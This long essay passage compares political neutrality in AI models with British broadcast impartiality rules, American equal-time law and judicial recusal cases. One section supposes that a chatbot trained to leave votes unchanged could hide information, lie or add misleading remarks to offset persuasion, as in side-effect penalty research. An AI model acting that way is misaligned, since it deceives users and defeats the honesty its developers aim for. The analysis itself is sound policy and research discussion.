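Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as "not favoring some political viewpoints over others", which is a standard for conduct. They argue that no AI system can fully meet it, because any answer on a political topic takes some position and the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. They add that moderate views are political positions too, so they do not provide a neutral point between left and right, and that inaction favours the stronger side. They also say that effects and intentions are difficult to measure.

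Several of these points are true but do not show that neutral conduct is impossible. A model can pass the side-swap test without locating a midpoint between left and right, because it only has to write an equally good speech for whichever side asks. Inaction favours the stronger side in its effects, but this does not show that the inactive party favoured anyone's viewpoint. The appeal to tolerance fails because, as Patten points out, a neutral policy can have a non-neutral justification. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss alternative views, allowing that neutrality in justifying political principles may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

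Fisher and colleagues also argue on technical grounds that neutrality is impossible. Training data and human raters introduce bias, and a model's answers also vary randomly, so a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer. This is good evidence that existing models are not perfectly neutral. But they themselves describe the complete removal of bias as "an unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than impossibility.

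The argument that neutrality is impossible because it is hard to measure is weaker still. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, makes this argument when it says neutrality is impossible partly because intent and impact are "hard to measure". But an effect can be neutral even if we can't prove it, just as a coin can be fair even though no number of tosses will prove it. Measurement is also often hard only because it is expensive. To estimate the difference between the two groups' turnout gains to within 2 percentage points either way, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a randomised trial would need about 9,000 people in each of four groups (A's and B's supporters, with and without the assistant). The total of about 37,000 people is a lot for a university but not for a company with many millions of users. The trial could show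 that the difference was small, though not that it was exactly zero.

Conduct is easier to measure, as Fisher and colleagues show in their own tests. On political opinion questions, R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without disclosing a bias in 20.8 per cent of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 0.7 per cent. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o also did the labelling and agreement in a small human check was only 75 per cent, but the gap is wide. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on more than 12,000 pairs of requests for and against a position. An automated judge graded 14.5 per cent of the pairs as not even-handed, and every model was least even-handed on the same topics. Because even-handedness varies by topic and can be graded, developers can improve it, whether or not any model ever achieves a perfect score.

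There is a real impossibility nearby, but it comes from combining definitions. The turnout example contains a small one, since no positive effect can be equal both per person and in total when the groups differ in size. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, discuss a better-known case from algorithmic fairness. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag borrowers who are likely to default. Half of one group will default and a fifth of another. In both groups the program catches 80 per cent of those who will default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do default. Take 1,000 people from each group:

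- In the group where 500 will default, the program flags 500 people, of whom 100 are reliable borrowers. That is 20 per cent of the group's 500 reliable borrowers.
- In the group where 200 will default, it flags 200 people, of whom 40 are reliable. That is 5 per cent of the group's 800 reliable borrowers.

The program is equally accurate in two respects, yet a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. Equalising that rate as well would require perfect prediction or equal default rates. Equal default rates would make the groups alike in the respect that matters here, so this exception resembles the symmetry condition above. Dai and Xiao also cite work on 18 real datasets that found many models close to satisfying the conflicting measures together. For political neutrality, they rely on Rawls and Raz and offer no comparable theorem.

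### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues formally define each of their eight approximations. In their notation, M is a model, M(x) is its output for request x, and k is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

| Approximation | Formal definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The model gives no answer |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The answer is related to the question but far in meaning from the direct answer y* |
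| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The answer presents all m reasonable viewpoints |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | An answer with bias i carries a description of that bias |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x, K) ≈ M(x, L) | The answer stays much the same when facts about the user or topic change from K to L |
| Reflective neutrality | For each user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a model that shares the user's bias |
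| System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | The developer describes the model's overall bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | The available models differ enough from one another |

None of these definitions includes an effect on anyone. Refusal, avoidance, pluralism, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality are rules of conduct. The two forms of transparency require disclosure but allow a slanted answer. Diversity describes the range of models available and does not specify how any one of them should behave.

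Some rules of conduct do not establish behavioural neutrality. A model meets the definition of refusal by declining a single request, but it is biased if it refuses only one side's requests, as Fisher and colleagues point out. Judging its neutrality therefore requires checking how it responds to the matching request. Uniform neutrality comes closest to the side-swap test because it compares cases. For example, Fisher and colleagues say a model should explain how to register to vote in the same way to users in liberal and conservative states.

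Reflective neutrality conflicts with uniform neutrality, but it can also pass a side-swap test if the tester swaps the user. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) reports research in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A model that told each community what it wanted to hear would flatter both equally. To rule this out, a tester also has to ask the same question, changing only the user, and check that the substance of the answer stays the same.

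The diversity measure has a technical weakness, because it uses variance, which can be higher in a lopsided market than in a balanced one. On a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), five models at −0.5 and five at 0.5 have a variance of 0.25, while nine models at −1 and one at 1 have a variance of 0.36. The lopsided market therefore counts as more diverse and, by this definition, passes a stricter threshold for neutrality.

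### Training a model to change nobody's mind

If developers can measure a model's effects, they might try to train the model to have none. Stray describes how a developer could do this for voting intentions, by having people talk with many versions of a model, measuring how far each version shifted their intended vote, and training the model until the shift was close to zero. Stray thinks this is feasible but would produce a machine that argues back, hides crucial information or even lies to keep people from changing their minds. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and the training would penalise those changes as heavily as changes caused by manipulation.

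The argument does not show that such a model would have to lie, because training might instead lead it to give bland answers or refuse to discuss politics, which also has little effect on votes. But if the developer also rewards helpfulness, so that the model has to say something, the signal equally rewards honest and dishonest ways of having no effect on votes.

The baseline determines how bad the incentive is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They subtract a penalty, βd, from the reward, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the weight given to that distance. In one of their simple simulated worlds, sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the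 baseline is the starting state, the program can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to talk users out of things they had learned elsewhere.

Comparing the world with one in which the program did nothing removes that incentive but creates another. In a second simulated world, the program earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the program, so the program collects the reward and then puts the vase back. A chatbot trained this way might give a user the correct unemployment figure, because users reward useful answers, and then add a misleading remark that restored the user's old opinion. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and counting its later consequences. But a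 chatbot would still be penalised for a true and persuasive sentence when it first gave it, so training would still favour leaving the sentence out.

Aiming for equal effects instead of no effects does not solve the problem. Suppose an accurate summary of the evidence on a carbon tax moves eight of every hundred undecided readers to one side and two to the other. A model trained to make those numbers equal could do so by understating the better-supported case or overstating the other. This objection is strongest when the effects are on beliefs, because beliefs should respond to evidence. In the turnout example, a developer could equalize the vote gains by sending B's supporters more reminders. That would be unequal treatment, but it would not require misleading anyone.

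Effects on beliefs are therefore more useful for auditing a model than for training it. Stray argues that a shift in users' votes towards Joe Biden is not by itself evidence of a biased chatbot, since either good arguments or missing information could have caused it. An auditor who finds such a shift has a reason to read the conversations. Stray would instead train models on whether people on each side say that an answer fairly includes their view.

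Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing a model's incentive to influence beliefs without rewarding it for keeping them unchanged. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it, and suggest political beliefs as an example. A news recommender that is rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding articles that its users like, or by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues would calculate its reward as if the users' tastes had developed as they would have under some default action. The recommender would then get no extra reward for clicks that depend on having changed its users' tastes, or for preventing those tastes from changing.

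This is close to a mathematical version of neutrality of aim, and Farquhar and colleagues compare it to asking judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. The recommender may still change people's politics as a side effect. The method is safe only if beliefs are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically, but say that proving stability is an open problem. Beyond a single time step, experiments also cannot identify the effects the calculation needs, so the developer has to rely on assumptions about how people's beliefs change.

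## What impartiality rules ask of broadcasters

British impartiality rules cover the content of programmes, not their effect on viewers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a channel for a one-sided programme without showing that it changed anyone's vote. A balanced programme would comply with the rules even if it shifted thousands of votes.

Ofcom's powers come from the *Communications Act 2003*. According to the Act's explanatory notes, its impartiality requirements are meant to keep programme services "free from undue bias" on political or industrial controversies and current public policy. Ofcom has expanded these requirements into a Broadcasting Code. Section 5 of the Code applies all year, and Section 6 adds rules for elections and referendums.

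### The Ofcom Code clause by clause

| Rule | What it requires | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Report news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality | Conduct, and partly appearance |
| 5.3 | Use no politician as newsreader, interviewer or reporter in a news programme, except in exceptional cases | Appearance |
| 5.4 | Keep the licence holder's own views on political controversies off the air | Conduct |
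| 5.5 | Preserve due impartiality on such controversies, within a programme or across a series | Conduct |
| 5.8 | Disclose any personal interest that would call a presenter's impartiality into question | Appearance |
| 5.9 | Let presenters give their own views only if alternative views get adequate representation | Conduct |
| 5.11, 5.12 | On major controversies, include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight | Conduct |
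| 6.2 | Give parties and independent candidates due weight, considering past or current support | Conduct |
| 6.4, 6.5 | Stop discussing election issues when polling stations open, and publish no polling-day opinion polls until they close | Conduct, for the sake of effects |
| 6.6 | Use no candidate as a presenter of any programme during the campaign | Conduct and appearance |
| 6.9 | If one candidate takes part in a constituency item, offer a place to the others with significant support | Conduct |
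| 6.10 | List every candidate in a constituency report | Conduct |

These rules all apply regardless of what the broadcaster intended. Even an owner who wants a fair debate may not use the channel to announce the company's opinion.

Appearance matters most in news. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2024) bases the judgment of a news item on how viewers are likely to perceive it, as well as on its content and presentation. Rule 5.3 goes further, since a channel could breach it by having a politician read a bulletin, even without any slant.

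Rules 6.4 and 6.5 come closest to regulating effects. They probably exist because a poll published at lunchtime could persuade some people not to vote. But the ban applies to every poll, whichever party it would have helped. Rule 6.7 in Ofcom's *Section six* (2024) uses the status quo as a baseline. Candidates may keep appearances in non-political programmes that were scheduled before the campaign, but broadcasters may not arrange new ones. A candidate who is already a regular on a quiz show therefore keeps an advantage that a rival can no longer gain.

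RT, the Russian state channel, tested whether a broadcaster could defend one-sided programmes by pointing to coverage elsewhere. Some of RT's programmes were about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. RT argued that it did not need to repeat the British government's perspective because the rest of the media had already supplied it. This was an appeal to outcome neutrality. If the baseline is everything else on British television, a programme that gives only the Russian view may make the whole debate more balanced.

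The High Court rejected the argument. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, it held that the rules do not allow Ofcom to consider other broadcasters' output, because the Act places the duty on "the person providing the service". The later appeal ruling was slightly narrower, according to a summary by another firm, Wiggin. It held that a dominant media narrative did not by itself override the impartiality requirements, and that RT's viewers, who probably numbered in the low thousands, would not all have perceived that narrative in the same way.

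### What "due" means

The Code requires only that impartiality be adequate and appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters do not have to divide time equally or represent every argument. The requirement also varies with the type of programme and channel, what the audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled the content in advance.

The qualification is older than Ofcom. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator of the time to make clear that a broadcaster could be duly impartial without "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from basic democratic principles. A presenter therefore does not have to be neutral about whether an election should be cancelled.

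Due weight can lower what a broadcaster owes to a side, as with the guest who believes vaccines contain microchips. It can also raise it on a major controversy, where a single brief objection at the end of an hour may be too little. A due-weight rule can still pass the side-swap test if the swap exchanges the sides' evidence and public support as well as their names. If clinical trials supported the microchip theorist and only rumours supported the researcher, the theorist should get the larger share of the programme.

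### Election coverage follows existing support

Rule 6.2 requires broadcasters to consider evidence of past electoral support, current support or both when deciding how much coverage to give a party. They must also consider giving appropriate coverage to parties and independent candidates with significant views. Ofcom says in its *Due impartiality and elections statement* that it puts more weight on past votes than on opinion polls. It promised an annual digest of both to help broadcasters decide. Parties can appeal to Ofcom. Wiggin's *Broadcasting during elections* (2026) summarises the reminder of the rule that Ofcom issued before the local elections of 7 May 2026.

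Suppose three parties won 500,000, 400,000 and 100,000 votes at the last election, and a channel divides 100 minutes between them in proportion, giving them 50, 40 and 10 minutes. If each minute wins a party 200 votes, they gain 10,000, 8,000 and 2,000. Each party's vote grows by 2 per cent, but the largest party's lead over the smallest increases by 8,000 votes. With equal time, each would gain about 6,700 votes and the leads would stay the same. Ofcom does not require exact proportions, but a rule of this kind gives more time to parties that are already stronger and is not designed to offset their advantage.

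There is a good argument for using past votes, because this year's broadcasts can't change them. Polls partly reflect recent coverage, so a party could get airtime because it was popular and become more popular because it got airtime. But using past votes puts new parties at a disadvantage. A party that won 2 per cent at the last election and now polls at 20 per cent depends on broadcasters giving the polls enough weight.

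Section 6 does not apply this weighting to every requirement. Rule 6.9 limits the offer of a place in a constituency discussion to candidates with significant support, but the list of names under Rule 6.10 must include every candidate, however little support they have.

### The BBC's own guidelines

The BBC has to meet Ofcom's standards and also writes its own guidelines. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the edition in force since 1 September 2025 puts the section on impartiality before the one on accuracy. The BBC's *Guidance* on impartiality calls the guidelines more demanding than the Ofcom Code, although both require due impartiality.

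Most of the principles concern conduct. The BBC promises to achieve due impartiality in all its output and to reflect a wide range of perspectives over an appropriate period, so that no significant strand of thought is "under-represented or omitted". Checking this would require looking at many programmes over time, because one interview with a trade unionist is very little evidence of how often the BBC interviews employers. The guidelines also say that the BBC's impartiality incorporates the principles of a democratic society, which continues an idea from the 1990 Act.

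Impartiality rules can also cover how a broadcaster is perceived. An earlier edition of the BBC guidelines did not require minority views to get the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but it warned that leaving out an important perspective could jeopardise "perceptions of the BBC's impartiality". Documentary Magazine asks whether everyone's perception counts equally, and whether the BBC can hope to avoid a perception of partiality "from someone, somewhere, ever". The hostile media effect means it probably can't. Public complaints are a reason to review a programme, but reviewers have to judge from the programme itself whether the complaints are right.

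### The fairness doctrine and equal time in the United States

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, applied the fairness doctrine. This rule required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. Stations did not have to give those views equal time or put them in the same programme. Both duties concerned conduct, and the duty on contrasting views was close to the present British standard.

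The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticising the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. The FCC told the station to give Cook time to reply, and the station objected that the order violated its freedom of speech. The Court answered that frequencies were scarce, that nobody had a constitutional right to a licence, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters.

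Broadcasters had also warned that stations would avoid controversy if they had to give airtime to a reply after every attack. The justices thought this speculative, but said they could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the volume and quality of coverage.

The FCC repealed the fairness doctrine in 1987, largely because it had concluded two years earlier that the doctrine discouraged the coverage it was meant to promote. A station that broadcast a programme about a nuclear power plant risked complaints, legal fees and demands for free airtime, while ignoring the plant was much less risky because the FCC seldom enforced the duty to cover issues. The FCC also argued that scarcity no longer justified the rule because the number of stations had grown. Congress had voted earlier in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

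This argument was about the doctrine's effects, but it did not depend on those effects being unequal. Even if the doctrine hurt supporters and opponents of the power plant equally, listeners would still have heard less about the plant. The evidence was moderately good, but much of it came from broadcasters' accounts of programmes they had dropped or avoided, and they had an interest in getting rid of the rule.

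A separate rule for candidates survived. Under Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to any rival for the same office who asks, regardless of their support in past elections. If ten people are running and a station gives one of them ten minutes, it may have to offer the other nine ten minutes each. Congress exempted "bona fide" news programmes and interviews in 1959, because otherwise few stations could have spared the airtime to interview candidates.

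Most of the argument is now about that exemption. According to the Daily Herald, the FCC decided in 2006 that *The Tonight Show With Jay Leno* qualified, and other talk shows relied on that decision for the next two decades. On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau announced that they could no longer do so. *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the notice as denying the exemption to interviews on a programme "motivated by partisan purposes". This condition concerns a programme's aim, which is much harder to establish from a recording than the conduct that the equal-time rule governs.

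ABC asked the FCC to confirm that its daytime talk show *The View* was exempt. Noveck (2026), in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, reports that the network argued that the FCC had settled the question in 2002 and that the constitution does not let government "sit in an editor's chair". The FCC had received more than 77,000 public comments by July. The show had been inviting fewer candidates since February, according to Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. The FCC's reasoning in 1987 would predict this decline. But this is only one programme, and its producers may have feared the regulator's particular interest in them more than the rule itself.

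The notice also raises a side-swap question. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, noted in its comments that the notice encouraged television broadcasters and talk shows to seek formal rulings but did not include radio. Conservative hosts dominate American talk radio, while several of the best-known television hosts are critics of President Trump. Wiley's lawyers thought the guidance would appear to apply equally to radio. If the FCC enforces it only against television, an even-handed rule will mostly restrict one side. Terry and Ugland (2026) make this complaint in the title of their law review article, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*.

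### GB News against Ofcom

GB News, a British news channel launched in 2021, has taken the regulator Ofcom to the High Court over two sets of programmes. Mrs Justice Collins Rice decided the first case for GB News and the second for Ofcom.

The first concerned Jacob Rees-Mogg, who hosted a discussion show on the channel while he was a Conservative MP. On 9 May 2023 he read out breaking news about a civil case against Donald Trump. The segment lasted 53 seconds, according to *GB News wins High Court challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows* (Glass, 2025). On 13 June he questioned a reporter in Nottingham after fatal stabbings there. Ofcom decided he had acted as a newsreader or interviewer without exceptional justification, in breach of Rule 5.3. It also found a breach of Rule 5.1, because it regarded a politician presenting news as inherently partial.

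Ofcom therefore objected to the appearance of partiality, based on who was speaking, and did not need to find a slanted sentence in either segment. The law firm CMS explains in *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News' judicial review* that the judge held that Rule 5.3 covers only news programmes, that Rees-Mogg's was a current affairs programme, and that no programme can be both. Rule 5.1 still applied, but it required Ofcom to assess each case on its facts. 11KBW's *Christopher Knight and David Glen in GB News / Ofcom Judicial Review* notes that a presenter's political office was relevant evidence of partiality but was not enough by itself. On 28 February 2025 the judge quashed both decisions, and two weeks later Ofcom (2025) withdrew three other breach decisions against the channel.

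Ofcom then proposed to extend Rule 5.3 to politicians who present news in any type of programme. Broadcasters objected that this could in practice stop politicians from presenting anything. In October 2025 Ofcom kept the rule's wording and changed only the guidance. If an MP presents news outside a news programme, Ofcom will now consider the MP's status together with the subject of the news and the MP's political position on it. An MP who reads a report of a train crash is therefore less likely to be found in breach than one who reads a report about a tax they have campaigned against.

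The result is a little odd, because Rees-Mogg could have broken Rule 5.3 by reading the same 53 seconds in the same voice in a news bulletin, but not by reading them in his own show. The difference must come from what viewers expect of a bulletin, but Ofcom says that audiences find the line between news and current affairs increasingly blurred.

The second case was about content. On 12 February 2024, in the months before a general election, a studio audience questioned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, live on GB News for an hour. Ofcom found that neither this programme nor any clearly linked and timely one gave due weight to a wide enough range of significant views. It found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform", in breach of Rules 5.11 and 5.12, and fined the channel £100,000.

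The High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026. According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), the channel argued that it had planned a series with different party leaders, and that Labour put its participation on hold when Ofcom announced its investigation. The judge replied that GB News should have made other arrangements. "There was no plan B," she said, and the channel had failed to maintain "a duly impartial outcome".

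GB News argued that its aim was neutral, but the argument failed because the Code requires broadcasters to air opposing views. Those views did not have to come from Labour's leader, so the channel could still have complied despite Labour's hesitation. The breach consisted of what the channel had and had not broadcast, although the judge's word "outcome" could suggest a test of effects. Sunak's party lost the election heavily that July, but this was no defence. The channel is considering an appeal.

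### The BBC and the edited Trump speech

A week before the 2024 American presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a documentary about Donald Trump. It included part of the speech he gave on 6 January 2021, shortly before his supporters stormed the Capitol. Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) describes a 12-second clip that joined remarks made nearly 55 minutes apart. Viewers heard Trump say that he would walk with the crowd to the Capitol and then, apparently without a pause, that they would "fight like hell". The clip left out his call to protest peacefully.

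The edit became a crisis in November 2025, when the *Daily Telegraph* published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. Tim Davie, the director-general, and Deborah Turness, the head of news, resigned on 9 November. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, apologised the next day for an "error of judgement" and accepted that the edit gave the impression of a direct call for violent action.

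The complaint about the clip concerned conduct, specifically accuracy. Splicing a speech to change its apparent meaning is wrong whoever the speaker is, and anyone could check for the fault by comparing the clip with the full recording. Prescott's wider complaint was that the BBC was biased. He objected, for instance, that *Panorama* had made no comparable programme about Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris. This is a side-swap argument, but one missing documentary is weak evidence of bias, since due impartiality can be achieved across a series and the two candidates had very different histories. Turness denied in her resignation statement that BBC News was institutionally biased. In his apology, Shah conceded the editing error, which the recordings proved, but not the general charge of bias.

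Trump also sued the BBC for defamation in Florida. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed a consumer protection claim but let the defamation claim proceed, finding that the complaint plausibly alleged "actual malice". In American law this means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Kuntz did not decide what the editors had in mind. Actual malice also does not require taking sides, since an editor with no interest in politics could be reckless about the truth. An editor who opposed Trump but quoted him accurately would not meet the definition.

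### Who decides how much is due

Equal time is easy to check with a stopwatch, but it works badly as a general rule for public debate. Someone has to decide how many sides there are, and a dispute over housing may have six. Equal time also produces false balance when the evidence strongly favors one side, a problem researchers have studied in reporting on climate change. And if inviting one candidate obliges a broadcaster to offer equal time to all the others, the easiest way to comply is to invite none of them.

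Due weight avoids these problems by relying on judgment, but critics object that the broadcaster makes that judgment first and the regulator may be reluctant to overrule it. Their main example is an interview with Trump that GB News showed in November 2025. The Week's *The rise of GB News* lists claims that the interviewer left unchallenged, including that climate change was a hoax and that parts of London were under sharia law. The New World's *GB News Dossier* (2026) reported in March that Ofcom had found the programme acceptable because guests disputed some of Trump's claims in the middle of the night. The Week, however, describes Ofcom as looking at possible breaches of its rules on impartiality and misleading material. Chris Banatvala, Ofcom's founding director of standards, told The New World he thought it was the most "nakedly partial" interview he had ever seen. GB News says it complies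 with its duties, and in a statement to Press Gazette it said The New World was as partisan as the magazine alleged GB News's audience was.

Ofcom's critics have also gone to court and to Parliament. In July 2026 the campaign group Good Law Project asked the High Court to review how Ofcom interprets and applies the Code (*Statement of Facts and Grounds*, 2026). The case also involves the broadcaster TalkSport. Barnett's *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026) describes an exchange in October between MPs and Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire. One MP suggested that Ofcom was too lenient with GB News, and mentioned that Stewart Purvis, a former Ofcom executive, had criticised its inaction. Cheshire replied that he encouraged Purvis and the journalist Alan Rusbridger to "set up a left-wing version of GB News". This would be neutrality through diversity, one of the eight approximations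 that Fisher and colleagues list for AI models. It is hard to reconcile with the RT rulings, in which the courts refused to let other channels' output excuse a one-sided programme.

The objection about discretion is serious, but it applies to equal time too. Under the American rule, the FCC decides which programmes are genuine news, and the dispute over *The View* shows how much can depend on that decision. It matters more whether outsiders can check the judgment. In elections they largely can, because Ofcom can publish vote shares in advance and a party can compare its airtime with them. No such count exists for the "significant views" on immigration or a war. For those subjects, a broadcaster could reasonably be required to record, before the programme went out, which views it considered significant and why. A regulator would then have firmer evidence than the broadcaster's later explanation.

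## When a judge must step aside

Ofcom judges a programme after it airs, but recusal rules apply mostly before a judge has decided anything. Courts therefore look at the judge's connection to the case and how it would appear to an outsider, because there is usually no decision yet whose effects on the two sides they could compare.

### Judges in their own cause

The oldest of these rules is that nobody may be a judge in their own cause. In English law, a judge who is a party to a case, or has a financial interest in its outcome, may not hear it unless the parties agree. The standard example is *Dimes v. Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal* (1852). Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld a ruling in favour of a canal company, apparently forgetting that he owned a large shareholding in it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set his order aside without asking whether the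 shares had influenced him, or even whether a reasonable person would have thought so.

The House of Lords (1999) extended the rule beyond money in *Pinochet (No 2)*. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in October 1998 because Spain wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. He claimed immunity as a former head of state. A lower court agreed with him, but on 25 November the Lords restored the arrest warrant by three votes to two. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity. Within two weeks Pinochet's lawyers learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was an unpaid director and chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. According to the Law Gazette, judges normally declare such an interest and invite the parties to object or accept it.

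A new panel set the ruling aside because Hoffmann had helped to run an organisation that promoted the same cause as one of the parties, although Pinochet's lawyers did not allege that he was actually biased. Lord Goff added that the conclusion would be the same even if Hoffmann had no opinion about the extradition. The panel also declined to investigate what the original judges had said about Amnesty in private, since nothing they had said could make a difference. A judge may still hear most cases involving a charity he supports. The panel treated this case as exceptional because Hoffmann had an active role in a charity closely allied to a party that was arguing for a particular result.

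Pinochet had asked the Lords either to cancel the whole order or to disregard Hoffmann's opinion. Disregarding it would have left a two-two tie, which would ordinarily have kept the lower court's ruling in force, so Pinochet could have gone home. The Lords instead ordered a new hearing before different judges, so that he would not face a panel on which four members had already made up their minds.

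Seven judges, none from the original panel, gave the new ruling in the House of Lords' *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999). Like the original panel, they denied Pinochet immunity, but on far fewer charges. Statewatch's *UK: Pinochet round two* reports that Britain and Spain could no longer try him for crimes committed between 1973 and 1976, the worst years of the repression. The narrower ruling is poor evidence that Hoffmann had been biased, because the new panel ruled on when torture committed abroad became a crime in English law, a question the original panel had largely passed over.

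### What a reasonable observer would think

A judge may also be a friend of one party or have insulted the other. Neither gives the judge an interest in the case, so courts consider how they would appear to others. In the United States, 28 U.S.C. § 455 requires federal judges to withdraw from any proceeding in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". It also lists specific grounds for withdrawal, including personal bias and any financial interest in a party, however small. The parties may waive an objection under the general standard if the judge tells them the facts, but they may not waive one based on the specific grounds.

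The English test comes from *Porter v Magill*, which the Lords decided in December 2001. Westminster City Council had sold homes at a discount that cost it £31 million, and an auditor held Dame Shirley Porter, its former leader, responsible for the loss. Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* explains that she objected that the auditor's press conference during his investigation made him look biased. Lord Hope asked whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" who had considered the facts would see a real possibility of bias. Porter lost because the press conference was an error of judgment but did not suggest to such an observer that the auditor had prejudged the case.

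This observer is neither complacent nor "unduly sensitive or suspicious", in the words of a 2008 ruling summarised in New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008). *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) reasonably calls the observer a fiction, since another judge decides what the observer would think. The fiction is still useful because the loser of a lawsuit is rarely the best person to say whether the judge was fair, and the hostile media effect suggests that the winner may not be much better placed to do so.

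A judge can fail the test without intending to favour anyone. In *Lawal v Northern Spirit* (2003), the lawyer for one side had sat as a part-time judge alongside lay members of the same employment tribunal. The Law Gazette reports that the Lords thought an observer might see a real possibility of subconscious bias in a lay member who later had to weigh that lawyer's arguments. The tribunal had already moved the appeal to members who had never sat with him.

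Unequal results alone seldom require a judge to step aside. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings alone are almost never a valid ground for recusal. A defendant who has lost ten motions out of ten may have lost because all ten were weak. The remedy for a wrong ruling is an appeal, in which another court considers the law and the evidence.

### Three million dollars for a judge's campaign

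American states that elect their judges have a harder problem, because a judge may owe the job to someone who later appears in court. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (Justia, 2009) describes an extreme case. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies for fraud and other wrongs by the coal company Massey. Before Massey appealed, its chairman, Don Blankenship, supported the lawyer Brent Benjamin against a sitting justice in an election for the state's highest court.

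Blankenship gave Benjamin's campaign $1,000, the legal maximum. He also gave almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed the sitting justice, and spent just over $500,000 on mailings and advertisements. The total of about $3 million was three times what Benjamin's own committee spent and more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together. Benjamin won with 53.3 per cent of the vote.

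Caperton asked Benjamin to withdraw from the appeal. Benjamin found no evidence that he was biased and refused. In November 2007 he joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. Two of his colleagues withdrew before a rehearing. One had been photographed on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose their replacements. The replacements voted on opposite sides, as the original pair had, and Massey won 3–2 again.

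In June 2009 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin's participation had violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on what an average judge might be tempted to do, and did not question Benjamin's own finding that he was impartial. The Court had reasoned the same way in 1927 about a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay only when he convicted them. The defendant did not have to prove that a $12 fee had influenced this mayor, though some mayors would no doubt have ignored it. Kennedy found it enough that Blankenship's influence was disproportionate and that, when he spent the money, everyone could foresee that the new justice would hear Massey's appeal. He declined to decide whether the money had won the election.

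Chief Justice John Roberts dissented and listed forty questions that he thought the majority had left open, including how much money is too much, whether a judge owes a "debt of hostility" to people who spent heavily against him, and what happens if the money came from a trade union with thousands of members. Roberts predicted that every losing party would describe its case as extreme, and that the resulting accusations of bias would damage confidence in the courts more than one judge's failure to withdraw. In a separate dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that lawyers would use the ruling as another litigation tactic.

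The questions are good ones, and "disproportionate" is vaguer than a rule against owning shares. But a clear rule limited to financial interests would have let Blankenship help choose the judge in his own case. The majority also expected the states' stricter codes of conduct to settle most disputes without a constitutional ruling.

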